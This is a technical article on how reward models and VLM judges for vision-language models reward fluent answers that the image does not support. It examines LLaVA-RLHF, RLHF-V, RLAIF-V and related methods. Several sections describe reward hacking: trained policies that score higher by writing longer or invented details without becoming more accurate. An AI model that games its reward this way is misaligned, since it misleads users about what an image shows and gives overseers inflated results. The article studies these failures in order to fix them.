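# Reward models that favour plausible answers the image does not support

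## How reward models score answers about images, and how their errors reach the trained model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Developers improve them partly by having a second model, called a reward model, rate their answers, and then training the VLM to make highly rated answers more likely. This works only if the reward model gives lower scores to answers that do not match the image. Often it gives high scores to fluent, detailed answers about things the image does not show.

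*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer says that the image does not show the name. The other gives a name and says it is inscribed on the bench. No name is visible, and human annotators chose the first answer, but a VLM asked to compare the two chose the second. If its verdict had been used as a training signal, it would have favoured inventing a name over admitting that the image does not show one.

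### What counts as a hallucination

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a VLM as a vision encoder that turns the image into numerical features, a large language model, and a network that aligns the two. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text. They then align the two on captioned images and fine-tune the combined model on questions and instructions about images.

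The language model has learned a great deal about which things usually occur together, and this shapes the errors. Li and colleagues examined four VLMs on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with labelled objects. In photographs of dining tables, on average 56 to 66 per cent of the objects the models invented were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables. Invented objects tend to be plausible, so a scorer that relies on the text alone is unlikely to catch them.

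A visual hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image contradicts or does not support. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts a whole output as hallucinated if it contains even one such claim. The invented name for the park is a hallucination even if nothing in the photograph contradicts it, because the photograph gives no evidence for it. An answer like this is ungrounded, meaning that its claims about the image are not based on what the image shows, however plausible it reads.

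*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into six types. The table gives an example of each type and that type's share of the errors two VLMs made when describing photographs.

| Type | What the answer confuses | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | a dog and a cat | 30.1% | 40.4% |
| Attribute | blue and red bicycles | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| Number | three and four people | 10.0% | 6.2% |
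| Text | "Restaurant" and "Welcome" on a sign | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| Relation | the left and the right side | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Fact | Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The percentages are shares of each model's errors, so they do not show how many errors it made. Errors can also lead to further errors. Wada and colleagues point out that a model that has mentioned apples where there are none may go on to describe where the apples are.

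### Two ways of counting

The two usual measures look only at objects, which account for less than half of the errors in the table. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which checks the objects in a caption against human annotations of the image. It has two versions:

per object = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

per caption = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

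One of their captioning models described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. There was no bench, so one of the three objects mentioned was invented, and the whole caption counted as hallucinated. The measure is sensitive to the length of the caption. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early open VLM, for a short caption, 32.7 per cent of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked for a "brief description", the texts were about 40 per cent longer and 62.7 per cent of them contained an invented object.

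For this reason they proposed POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects are random ones, the most common ones in the dataset, or ones that usually appear with what the image shows, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. When the absent objects were random, LLaVA answered yes 95 per cent of the time. It therefore confirmed almost every object that was present, but because the correct answer to half of the questions was no, it got only 54 per cent right.

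Published POPE scores may not be comparable, because evaluators extract the yes or no from a model in several ways. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) could not verify which way any of the published baselines in its survey had used. Both CHAIR and POPE would also miss an invented name on a real bench, because they check only whether objects are present.

### From preferences to scores

A preference pair, such as the two park answers, consists of two answers to the same image and question, with a label for the better one. A reward model learns from many pairs to score any single answer. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built one by replacing the output layer of a VLM, which predicts words, with a layer that produces one number.

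The standard training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in detail. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write I for the image, x for the question, y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the score. Then

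P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(I, x, y⁺) − r(I, x, y⁻) )

loss = −log σ( r(I, x, y⁺) − r(I, x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference into a probability. With equal scores the probability is one half and the loss 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Training adjusts the reward model to bring the average loss down. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, used this loss, image included, in the first experiment to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a VLM.

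The formula includes the image but does not require the score to depend on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that adding to the score any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference unchanged. For a VLM the prompt includes the image, so whatever the reward model extracts from the image alone, such as the fact that it shows a park with a bench, cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. The image can affect the loss only where the score depends on how the image relates to the wording of a particular answer, e.g. when the reward model marks down "inscribed on the bench" because the bench is blank.

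That is hard to learn, and the data may offer an easier pattern. If the preferred answers in a dataset are usually longer or more carefully phrased, a score r(x, y) that ignores the image can bring the loss nearly as low. A pattern that predicts the preferred answer from the wording alone is a text-only shortcut. To look for such shortcuts, Li and colleagues trained reward models on the same loss without the image.

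### Judges and AI feedback

Instead of training a reward model, developers can prompt a general VLM to score or compare answers. A VLM used this way is called a judge. It receives the image, the question, the answers and instructions on what to value, and returns a verdict that developers use for evaluation or as a source of reward. A simple table can convert verdicts into rewards. One set-up in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives +2.0 for "grounded", +0.5 for "partially grounded" and −2.0 for "not grounded". Labels and scores from a model instead of a person are called AI feedback.

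AI feedback is common practice. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models, describes using an earlier VLM to discard training questions whose answers were hard to verify. The reinforcement-learning stage combined fixed rules with judge models that scored answers against a reference answer.

With a reference answer, a judge can score a response without seeing the image. *VisionThink* (2025) uses a language model to compare the response with the reference purely as text, partly to avoid the limitations of VLMs. This requires somebody to have already established the right answer. An open request to describe a photograph often has no reference answer, so the scorer must check the response against the image itself.

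### Four routes from score to behaviour

The model in training is called the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is reinforcement learning in the usual sense: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the answers that scored better than expected more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally the version from before this stage. The aim is to maximise

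average of r(I, x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) a measure of how far their output probabilities differ, and β the price of moving away.

PPO trains an additional network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does not use this network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because of this division, a small lead in score can earn as large a reward as a big one. For example, three of four answers to the park question might admit that the name is not visible, while the fourth invents a name. If the three honest answers receive equal scores and the invented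 one scores higher, its reward is about +1.7 and theirs are about −0.6, whether the lead is 2 points or a tenth of a point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with separate scores during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can pursue PPO's objective by training the policy on preference pairs directly, with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

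This is the same Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy's own change in probability replacing the reward model's score. A label that wrongly favours the invented park name affects the policy directly, with no reward model in between to average out the error.

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the scorer picks one. This leaves the policy unchanged, but it can quickly make errors more common in the answers users receive. Suppose the policy invents a name in one answer out of ten, and the scorer always ranks an invented name first. With 16 answers, the probability that the user receives an invented name is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81 per cent. When developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, a procedure known as rejection sampling, the policy learns the error too.

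### How much a scoring error matters

The four routes have more in common than their mechanics suggest. PPO and DPO pursue the same objective, GRPO uses the same kind of penalty, and best-of-N approaches the same objective in the limit, a result that *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) takes from earlier work. For the objective itself the best possible policy has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO:

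π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(I, x, y) / β )

It follows that if the scorer overrates the ungrounded answer by 1 point and β is 0.5, the odds of that answer against the grounded one rise by a factor of e^(1/0.5) = e², about 7.4, compared with what correct scores would have produced. If correct scores would have led the policy to give the invented name in 20 per cent of cases and the honest answer in 80, the faulty scores raise the invented name's share to 65 per cent. With β at 0.1, the factor would be e^10, roughly 22,000. A "point" has no fixed meaning across reward models, so the effect depends on the size of the error relative to β. These figures also assume that training reaches the optimum, and real training usually stops well short of it.

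In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far to optimise against a reward model for text. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised against a small model, by PPO or by best-of-N, the large model's score first rose and later fell. This is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward without getting better at the intended task. The KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the trade-off, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

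A similar pattern appeared in captioning in 2018, before reward models were used there. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning models before and after reinforcement learning on CIDEr, an automatic score for similarity to human captions. In one model, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. CIDEr improved in all five models they compared this way, but hallucination increased in three, stayed level in one and fell slightly in one. Training on a flawed score is therefore likely, but not certain, to increase hallucination.

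A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs also does not determine how good it is for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one.

### Three possible causes

The scorer may prefer the invented park name because it cannot detect the error. A reward model that starts from a weak VLM inherits its poor visual recognition. Sun and colleagues gave this explanation for their preliminary experiments, in which the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's answers. If this is the cause, a better vision encoder should help, and so should giving the reward model written facts about the image.

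Alternatively, the scorer detects the error but gives it little weight. When Zou and colleagues put the park question directly to the VLM that had chosen the invented name, it correctly answered that the image does not reveal the name. Correcting its earlier choice would require changing its instructions or judging procedure rather than improving its perception of the image.

Another possible explanation, which Li and colleagues favour, is that the training data never required the scorer to use the image. This applies most directly to reward models, because they learn from preference pairs in which the text alone may be enough to pick out the preferred answer. If this explanation is right, the remedy would be to give more weight in training to pairs whose wording points to the wrong answer.

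These causes can occur together, and a low benchmark score does not show which are present. Removing the image only partly separates them, because a judge that overrates detail and a reward model that learned a shortcut will both perform about as well without it. Asking the scorer the question directly shows whether it can detect the error. Changing the image so that the false claim becomes true shows whether the verdict depends on the image.

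## LLaVA-RLHF (2023): a reward model that missed hallucinations

LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues released in September 2023, was the first VLM trained by RLHF. They started from LLaVA and traced its hallucinations to two sources. First, GPT-4 had written LLaVA's 150,000 training conversations from captions and object positions, without seeing the images, and some of the text did not match them. Second, even answers written by people can include details that the model cannot make out. A person who can read "Roly's Café" on a menu gives that name as the right answer, but if the model cannot read the lettering, training on that answer teaches it to guess names. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by rewarding the model for admitting that the name is unclear.

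### A scorer that began as the policy

The team first fine-tuned LLaVA on 98,000 of the GPT-4 conversations and 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets. The resulting model answered 10,000 questions twice, and 28 crowd workers chose between the two answers. They were instructed to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if the two were equal in that respect.

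Workers did not apply this rule consistently. On a held-out set, they agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time. One worked example in their instructions also contradicts itself, at least as printed in the paper. The label favours an answer about a cat on a couch, but according to the explanation, that answer gets the position of the paws wrong and the other answer is correct.

Sun and colleagues built the reward model from the fine-tuned VLM, so it started with the policy's visual weaknesses. If the vision encoder loses the lettering on a shop sign, the policy guesses the text, and a reward model that works from the same features cannot detect that the guess is wrong. The policy tends to hallucinate where its vision fails, so a reward model derived from it is least reliable on hallucinations, the errors it most needs to detect.

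The final reward model picked the human choice in 65 per cent of 500 held-out pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Sun and colleagues note that this is close to the workers' own agreement rate of 69 per cent. Poor vision may therefore be only part of the problem, because a model can hardly learn a distinction that workers label so inconsistently.

The policy in the main comparison had 7 billion parameters (7B). The team tried reward models of 7B and 13B. The larger one also received higher-resolution images, 336 pixels a side instead of 256. PPO ran for about 500 steps on 72,000 questions.

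### MMHal-Bench and its text-only grader

To measure the result, the team wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions about images, twelve for each of eight types. The types include counting, spatial relations, full descriptions and questions about absent objects. One question is whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, when the bread has no jam. The team chose questions on which the original 13B LLaVA hallucinated, so the set is harder than everyday questions.

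GPT-4 grades the answers. Its public version accepted only text at the time, so instead of the image, it receives a list of object categories, the question and a human-written reference answer. An answer without hallucination scores from 3 (not informative) to 6 (very informative, with good analysis). An answer with a hallucination scores from 0 to 2, also depending on how informative it is.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on this scale. A reply such as "this cannot be determined from the image" should get at least 3 points, while a rich description with one wrong detail gets at most 2. The average score can also rise without any fall in hallucination if the wrong answers become more informative.

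Researchers disagree about how well the grader detects hallucinations. Sun and colleagues found that, for two models, GPT-4 agreed with people in 94 per cent of cases. Yu, Yao and colleagues, in *RLHF-V*, found the grader unreliable because the written annotations leave out much of what the images show, and had people judge hallucination instead. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, repeated the grading with GPT-4o and found that its results had a correlation of 0.75 with human evaluation. They also judged about a fifth of the questions they sampled to be faulty, for example because the reference answer was wrong or unclear.

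The benchmark is still in use, but the model that grades it varies between papers. *SHIELD* (2025) used a newer GPT-4 because OpenAI had deprecated the original one, and *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) kept the original instructions but used GPT-4.1 mini. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Higher scores, but no fewer hallucinations

The table gives the full ablation, where Sun and colleagues varied the training data, the reward model and the method. All policies have 7 billion parameters. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general visual ability. The POPE figure is an F1 score, which falls both when a model confirms absent objects and when it denies present ones. On LLaVA-Bench, which measures general helpfulness, GPT-4 rates each answer against one written by text-only GPT-4, and a score of 100 means the ratings are equal.

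| Training | Reward model | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | none | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| + yes/no questions | none | 42.9 | 82.0 | 30.4 | 2.0 |
| + multiple-choice questions | none | 48.5 | 79.8 | 34.7 | 1.1 |
| + human captions | none | 37.8 | 77.6 | 46.6 | 1.5 |
| + all three | none | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Original data, then RLHF | 7B | 40.0 | 78.2 | 85.4 | 1.4 |
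| All three, then RLHF | 7B | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| All three, then RLHF | 13B | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| All three, then factually augmented RLHF | 13B | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF with the 13B reward model raised the policy's LLaVA-Bench score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left its MMHal-Bench score at 1.8, so its answers were rated higher without becoming more accurate about the images. Sun and colleagues argue that the policy learned to write longer answers because the reward model scored them higher. The ablation doesn't report answer lengths, so this remains an interpretation, and later work on judges indicates that length is not the only factor.

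The second row shows the benchmark's weakness. Adding only yes/no questions gave the second-best MMHal-Bench score in the table and the worst LLaVA-Bench score, presumably because the model had learned to answer very briefly.

The last row uses factually augmented RLHF, which gives the reward model written facts along with the image, both when it learns from the human comparisons and when it scores the policy. These facts are five human-written captions for most images and three written rationales for the multiple-choice questions. In the paper's illustration, the policy cannot read a sign clearly and guesses "American Fast Food". According to the caption, the sign advertises Mexican fast food, so the reward model can reject the guess without reading the sign itself.

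The method also adds rewards that follow fixed rules. A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question earns 2 points. Answers lose points in proportion to their length in tokens (words or pieces of words), at a rate that depends on the kind of question. A 200-token answer loses about 2 points on a general question and about 9 on a request for a detailed description. For complex reasoning, longer answers instead earn a small bonus.

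With these changes, the model scored 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs", but their more detailed results do not support this. After reinforcement learning, the share of MMHal-Bench answers containing a hallucination went from 67 to 68 per cent for the 7B model and from 55 to 57 per cent for the 13B model. These differences amount to one or two answers out of 96, so the hallucination rate was essentially unchanged. The average score rose because answers became more informative, which earns a higher score within the separate ranges for right and wrong answers.

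In a blind comparison at 7B, evaluators preferred LLaVA-RLHF 35 times and its predecessor 20 times, with 41 ties. They were judging overall quality, which can differ from accuracy, as two examples in the paper show. When asked the sex of a motorcycle's rider, LLaVA said a woman and the fine-tuned version said a man. LLaVA-RLHF correctly replied that the image shows only a parked motorcycle. When asked where another photograph was taken, it named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said that a sign gave the airport's name. The paper presents this answer as an example of greater helpfulness. But the reference answer mentions only a slogan welcoming people to Houston, which has more than one large airport, so the name may be a plausible guess.

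### What the captions show about the cause

Moving from the 7B reward model to the 13B one, which also used higher-resolution images, added 5.6 points on LLaVA-Bench but nothing on MMHal-Bench. If the reward model had missed errors only because its vision was too poor, better vision should have helped, as should written facts. The larger model may have been better mainly at recognising the kind of answer people like.

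Adding captions coincided with an improvement of 0.3, but length penalties and rewards for correct answers were added at the same time. Without a run that adds only captions, it is unclear how much they contributed. If length was the problem, a length penalty alone might have produced a similar gain.

Even if the captions helped, the scorer might only be comparing the answer with their text, not using the image. Giving it captions from a different photograph would test this. The scorer would keep most of its accuracy if it relied on the image, but lose it if it only matched words.

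The augmented reward model also helped little when Sun and colleagues used it to filter LLaVA's training data. Removing 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the data raised the LLaVA-Bench score by less than a point and left the other benchmark scores largely unchanged. They suggest that the reward model may have been too weak and that filtering gives the policy no feedback on its own mistakes.

The remedy works only for images that people have already described. The training photographs came from COCO, which has five human captions for each image, but a new photograph has none. A VLM could write the captions instead, but it might pass its own hallucinations to the scorer as facts. Even human captions usually cover only the main contents of a scene, so a caption that mentions a park bench would not contradict an invented inscription on it.

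### M-HalDetect: a label for each part of a sentence

A single choice between two long answers gives little information about which words were wrong. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023), published a month before LLaVA-RLHF, introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset with finer labels. A VLM called InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators then marked the parts of every sentence as accurate, inaccurate, "analysis" or unsure. "Analysis" meant subjective remarks that the image can neither confirm nor refute, such as praise for the vibrancy of urban life.

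Gunjal and colleagues trained reward models on these labels to judge one sentence, or part of a sentence, at a time. They scored a whole description by averaging the negative log-probability that each sentence contains no hallucination, so lower is better. The model with two classes, accurate and inaccurate, classified 79 per cent of sentences correctly. But it counted analysis as accurate and gave such passages very good scores, which would have led best-of-N selection to favour vague commentary over description. They therefore used a version with analysis as a third class.

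They tested it on 50 new images and had people mark the errors. The figures are the share of descriptive text that was accurate, excluding analysis.

| Model | One answer | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| LLaVA | 80.5% | 83.4% | not tested |
| mPLUG-Owl | 47.6% | 70.7% | not tested |

Gunjal and colleagues' reward model also started from the VLM whose answers it scored, yet using it to choose among 64 answers cut InstructBLIP's errors by more than half. This complicates the explanation that a reward model inherits the VLM's blind spots. A model can apparently learn to recognise many of its own errors when its training labels mark them. The comparison with LLaVA-RLHF is loose, though, because best-of-N puts less pressure on a scorer than PPO does. Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic and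 perhaps less precise.

They trained InstructBLIP on the labels directly as well, with a variant of DPO that needs no preference pairs. Each labelled part s has its own loss:

loss(s) = −log σ( ± β log[π(s) / π_ref(s)] )

The sign is positive for accurate parts and negative for inaccurate ones. Ordinary DPO makes a whole rejected answer less likely, including its correct statements, whereas this method makes only the inaccurate words less likely. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent when Gunjal and colleagues left analysis out of the loss, but it was 70 per cent when they counted analysis as inaccurate. They suspect that penalising analysis discouraged InstructBLIP's usual closing remark, so the model kept writing after it had run out of accurate content.

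### RLHF-V: people rewrite the errors

M-HalDetect only marks errors, whereas for RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct them. If a description gives the time on a clock as 11:20 when the clock shows 15:26, the annotator changes the time and leaves the rest alone. The original and the corrected text form a preference pair. The dataset had only 1,400 pairs, with an average of 64 words and between two and three corrections each.

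Two answers that a model writes independently differ in length, style and many harmless word choices, and training can reinforce any of these differences instead of the one that decided the preference. In a corrected pair, nearly all the words are the same. The two texts are identical up to the first correction, so their terms in the DPO loss cancel exactly up to that point. After it, the shared words differ only in the text that precedes them. The training signal therefore comes mostly from the words that the annotator changed.

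Yu and colleagues strengthened this with a weight γ on the corrected words, which they set to 5:

log π(y) = (1/N) · [ Σ log p(unchanged words) + γ · Σ log p(corrected words) ]

N is the number of unchanged words plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If 8 of 64 words are corrected, their share of the total weight rises from 12.5 to about 42 per cent.

People then checked 146 answers from each model for hallucinations. The base model, Muffin, had at least one in 74.7 per cent of its answers. Fine-tuning it on human-annotated questions, without any preference data, lowered this to 65.1 per cent. Ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs lowered it to 57.5 per cent, and adding the weight γ lowered it to 55.5 per cent. Adding the weight made a difference of only three answers, so the corrections mattered much more than the weighting. In the same test, LLaVA-RLHF had hallucinations in 72.6 per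 cent of its answers and the original LLaVA in 80.8 per cent.

In the most direct comparison between the two kinds of feedback, Yu and colleagues replaced the corrections with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's preference pairs. They found that 200 corrected answers reduced hallucination about as much as all 2,200 pairs.

Training on corrections can also make a model worse in other ways. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) trained a newer LLaVA on an enlarged RLHF-V dataset of 5,700 pairs. Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.95 to 3.15, but its score on a version of LLaVA-Bench fell from 80.9 to 70.6, and its recall of the objects in COCO images dropped from 68 to 64 per cent. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from giving less detailed answers.

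Reward models trained on corrected pairs may also learn a new shortcut. Amirloo and colleagues trained one on RLHF-V, and it chose the better answer in 86 per cent of held-out pairs from the same dataset. On POVID, a dataset in which GPT-4V had inserted errors into good answers, it was right only 12 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on POVID scored 99 per cent on POVID and 24 per cent on RLHF-V. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so each model had learned a cue that favours the worse answer in the other dataset. They may have learned to recognise edited text, since the edited answer is the better one in RLHF-V and the worse one in POVID. A reward model that checked answers against the image should have done well on both.

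Labelling in finer detail also takes people more effort than choosing between two answers, and developers soon began using models to do it. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used proprietary models to label hallucinations sentence by sentence. RLAIF-V, from the same year, used open models to check answers claim by claim.

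## RLAIF-V (2024): AI feedback given claim by claim

The first large collections of AI feedback for VLMs relied on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. For *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) used it to rate whole answers. They gathered 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images, and at least four models from a pool of twelve answered each instruction. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four answers in a single request, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (consistency with the image) and ethics. This cost about 0.4 US cents per instruction, compared with 50 cents for each human comparison in LLaVA-RLHF.

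The answer with the higher average rating became the preferred one, so faithfulness made up only a third of the label. For example, an answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics would beat one rated 3, 4 and 5, although it is less faithful. The helpfulness and faithfulness ratings had similar distributions, and Li and colleagues infer that GPT-4V's helpfulness rating probably influenced its faithfulness rating. The similarity is weak evidence for this, since a good answer should score well on both.

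GPT-4V agreed with people in 76 per cent of 200 comparisons, as often as people agreed with one another. The first version of the project, *Silkie* (2023), had reported 83 per cent on 100 comparisons. GPT-4V had misjudged the image in some of the disagreements, but its labels reflected more than a preference for length. DPO on these labels raised the perception score of Qwen-VL-Chat, an open VLM, from 1,439 to 1,540 on a general benchmark. When Li and colleagues instead labelled the longest answer as the best, the score fell to 1,334.

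*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID, a method that needs no ratings. It takes an existing answer as the preferred one and has GPT-4V write hallucinations into a copy, which becomes the rejected one. One original describes two men in a small boat, one of them watching a television. In the rejected version, both men are watching it and the boat also contains fishing poles. A second stage adds noise to the image during training, so that the policy relies on which things usually occur together. After "a knife and", it may then favour "fork" although the image shows a plate. POVID uses these wrong continuations as further rejected text.

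Nobody has to find the errors in such pairs, because GPT-4V inserted them. But the 17,000 preferred answers came from LLaVA's training conversations, which also contain errors. Both POVID and VLFeedback also contain text-only shortcuts.

### From an answer to a count of wrong claims

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, set out to produce good labels without GPT-4V or human annotators. Several of them had also worked on RLHF-V. Open VLMs of the time were poor at rating a long answer as a whole, but checking one fact at a time is easier. The method works as follows:

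1. The policy answers the same question several times, with identical settings but different random seeds. The answers therefore share a style and differ mainly in content.
2. A language model splits each answer into atomic claims, i.e. single facts that a model can check separately. It leaves out opinions.
3. It turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
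4. A VLM, called the labeller, receives the image and one question at a time, and gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no".
5. The score of an answer is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes".
6. Two answers with different scores form a preference pair, and the policy trains on these pairs with DPO.

The updated policy then writes new answers and the process repeats. Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 instructions each. They kept at most two pairs per instruction. They also removed pairs whose preferred answer was too short, until preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than a word on average.

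Suppose a photograph shows a green bench beside a path, with a bicycle leaning against it. Answer A makes five claims about the photograph and answer B makes four. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Question | Yes | No | Counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is there a bench? | 0.98 | 0.01 | |
| A | Is the bench green? | 0.90 | 0.08 | |
| A | Is the bench beside a path? | 0.93 | 0.05 | |
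| A | Is a bicycle leaning against the bench? | 0.88 | 0.10 | |
| A | Is a name inscribed on the bench? | 0.44 | 0.52 | ✓ |
| B | Is there a bench? | 0.98 | 0.01 | |
| B | Is the bench brown? | 0.12 | 0.85 | ✓ |
| B | Is the bench beside a path? | 0.93 | 0.05 | |
| B | Is a dog lying next to the bench? | 0.03 | 0.96 | ✓ |

A scores −1 and B scores −2, so A is preferred. Both answers mention the bench and the path, so if the labeller were wrong about either, both scores would change by the same amount and the order would stay the same. Answers sampled from one model tend to share many claims, which is another advantage of sampling them this way.

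The score also ignores the labeller's confidence. In the example, the labeller is almost undecided about the inscription and nearly certain about the dog, yet the two claims count equally. Training on the pair favours everything in answer A, including the invented name. An honest answer can also be hard to score, because the instructions for step 3 keep negative words in the question. "The name is not visible" becomes "Is the name not visible?", which a model could confirm with either "yes" or "no".

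### What the splitting contributed

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of splitting answers into claims by training LLaVA 1.5 7B on labels from different sources. They measured how often people agreed with the labels. They also used Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions, to measure the percentage of the model's answers that contained an invented object after training. Before training, the figure was 54.5 per cent.

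| Source of the labels | Human agreement | Answers with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V, whole answers (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Without splitting, training had almost no effect. With it, an open model's labels reduced hallucination more than GPT-4V's did.

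The agreement figures are inflated because a label counted as correct even when people found the two answers equally good. They are therefore not comparable with the 76 per cent for VLFeedback above. The three figures for open labellers also correspond exactly to 29, 20 and 27 out of 30, which suggests a small sample. The difference between 29 and 20 would still be convincing, but the one between 29 and 27 could easily be chance.

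The comparison also changed the criterion. For whole answers, the labeller followed a long prompt and gave one score for both helpfulness and trustworthiness, while the yes/no questions covered only whether a claim was true. Part of the gain may come from this narrower criterion, and rating whole answers for truth alone would show how much.

Sampling both answers from the policy mattered too. In a separate test with the instructions from RLHF-V, 10.1 per cent of the trained model's answers contained an invented object. When Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with the human-corrected ones from RLHF-V, the share rose to 25.7 per cent, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. They suspect that the human text introduced superficial patterns, which the policy learned instead. A policy may also learn less from answers it would rarely write itself.

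### Results of the full runs

After four rounds of training with LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the labeller, the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's answers that contained an invented object fell from 54.5 to 10.5 per cent. The labeller's own rate was 12.6 per cent, and a version of LLaVA 1.5 trained with POVID had a rate of 48.1 per cent on the same test.

In the human check used for RLHF-V, the share of answers with any kind of hallucination fell from 67.1 to 44.5 per cent. Object hallucination fell by four fifths but overall hallucination by only a third, so most of the remaining errors probably concerned other things, such as colours, numbers and text.

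In a second run, OmniLMM 12B labelled its own answers. The share of answers with an invented object fell from 19.4 to 4.5 per cent, and the share in which people found any hallucination fell from 52.7 to 35.6 per cent. GPT-4V's rates in these tests were 13.6 and 45.9 per cent, and the paper bases its claim of "super GPT-4V trustworthiness" on this comparison. On MMHal-Bench, however, GPT-4V still hallucinated less often, in 28.1 per cent of answers against 32.3 per cent for OmniLMM 12B.

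Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark, RefoMB, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4V's. A score of 50 per cent means the two models are equal. The 12B model scored 58 per cent for trustworthiness but only 28 per cent overall. It made fewer errors than GPT-4V but was less helpful. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how the method compares with today's leading models.

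### Fewer errors or fewer claims

The score counts wrong claims and gives no credit for correct ones. "There is a bench" would score 0 and beat answer A, which gets four things right and one wrong. Using the share of wrong claims would not prevent this, because an answer that makes only one claim and gets it right would still get the best possible score. The share could change the ranking only when both answers contain errors. For example, an answer with two wrong claims out of ten loses on the count to an answer with one wrong out of four, but wins on the share.

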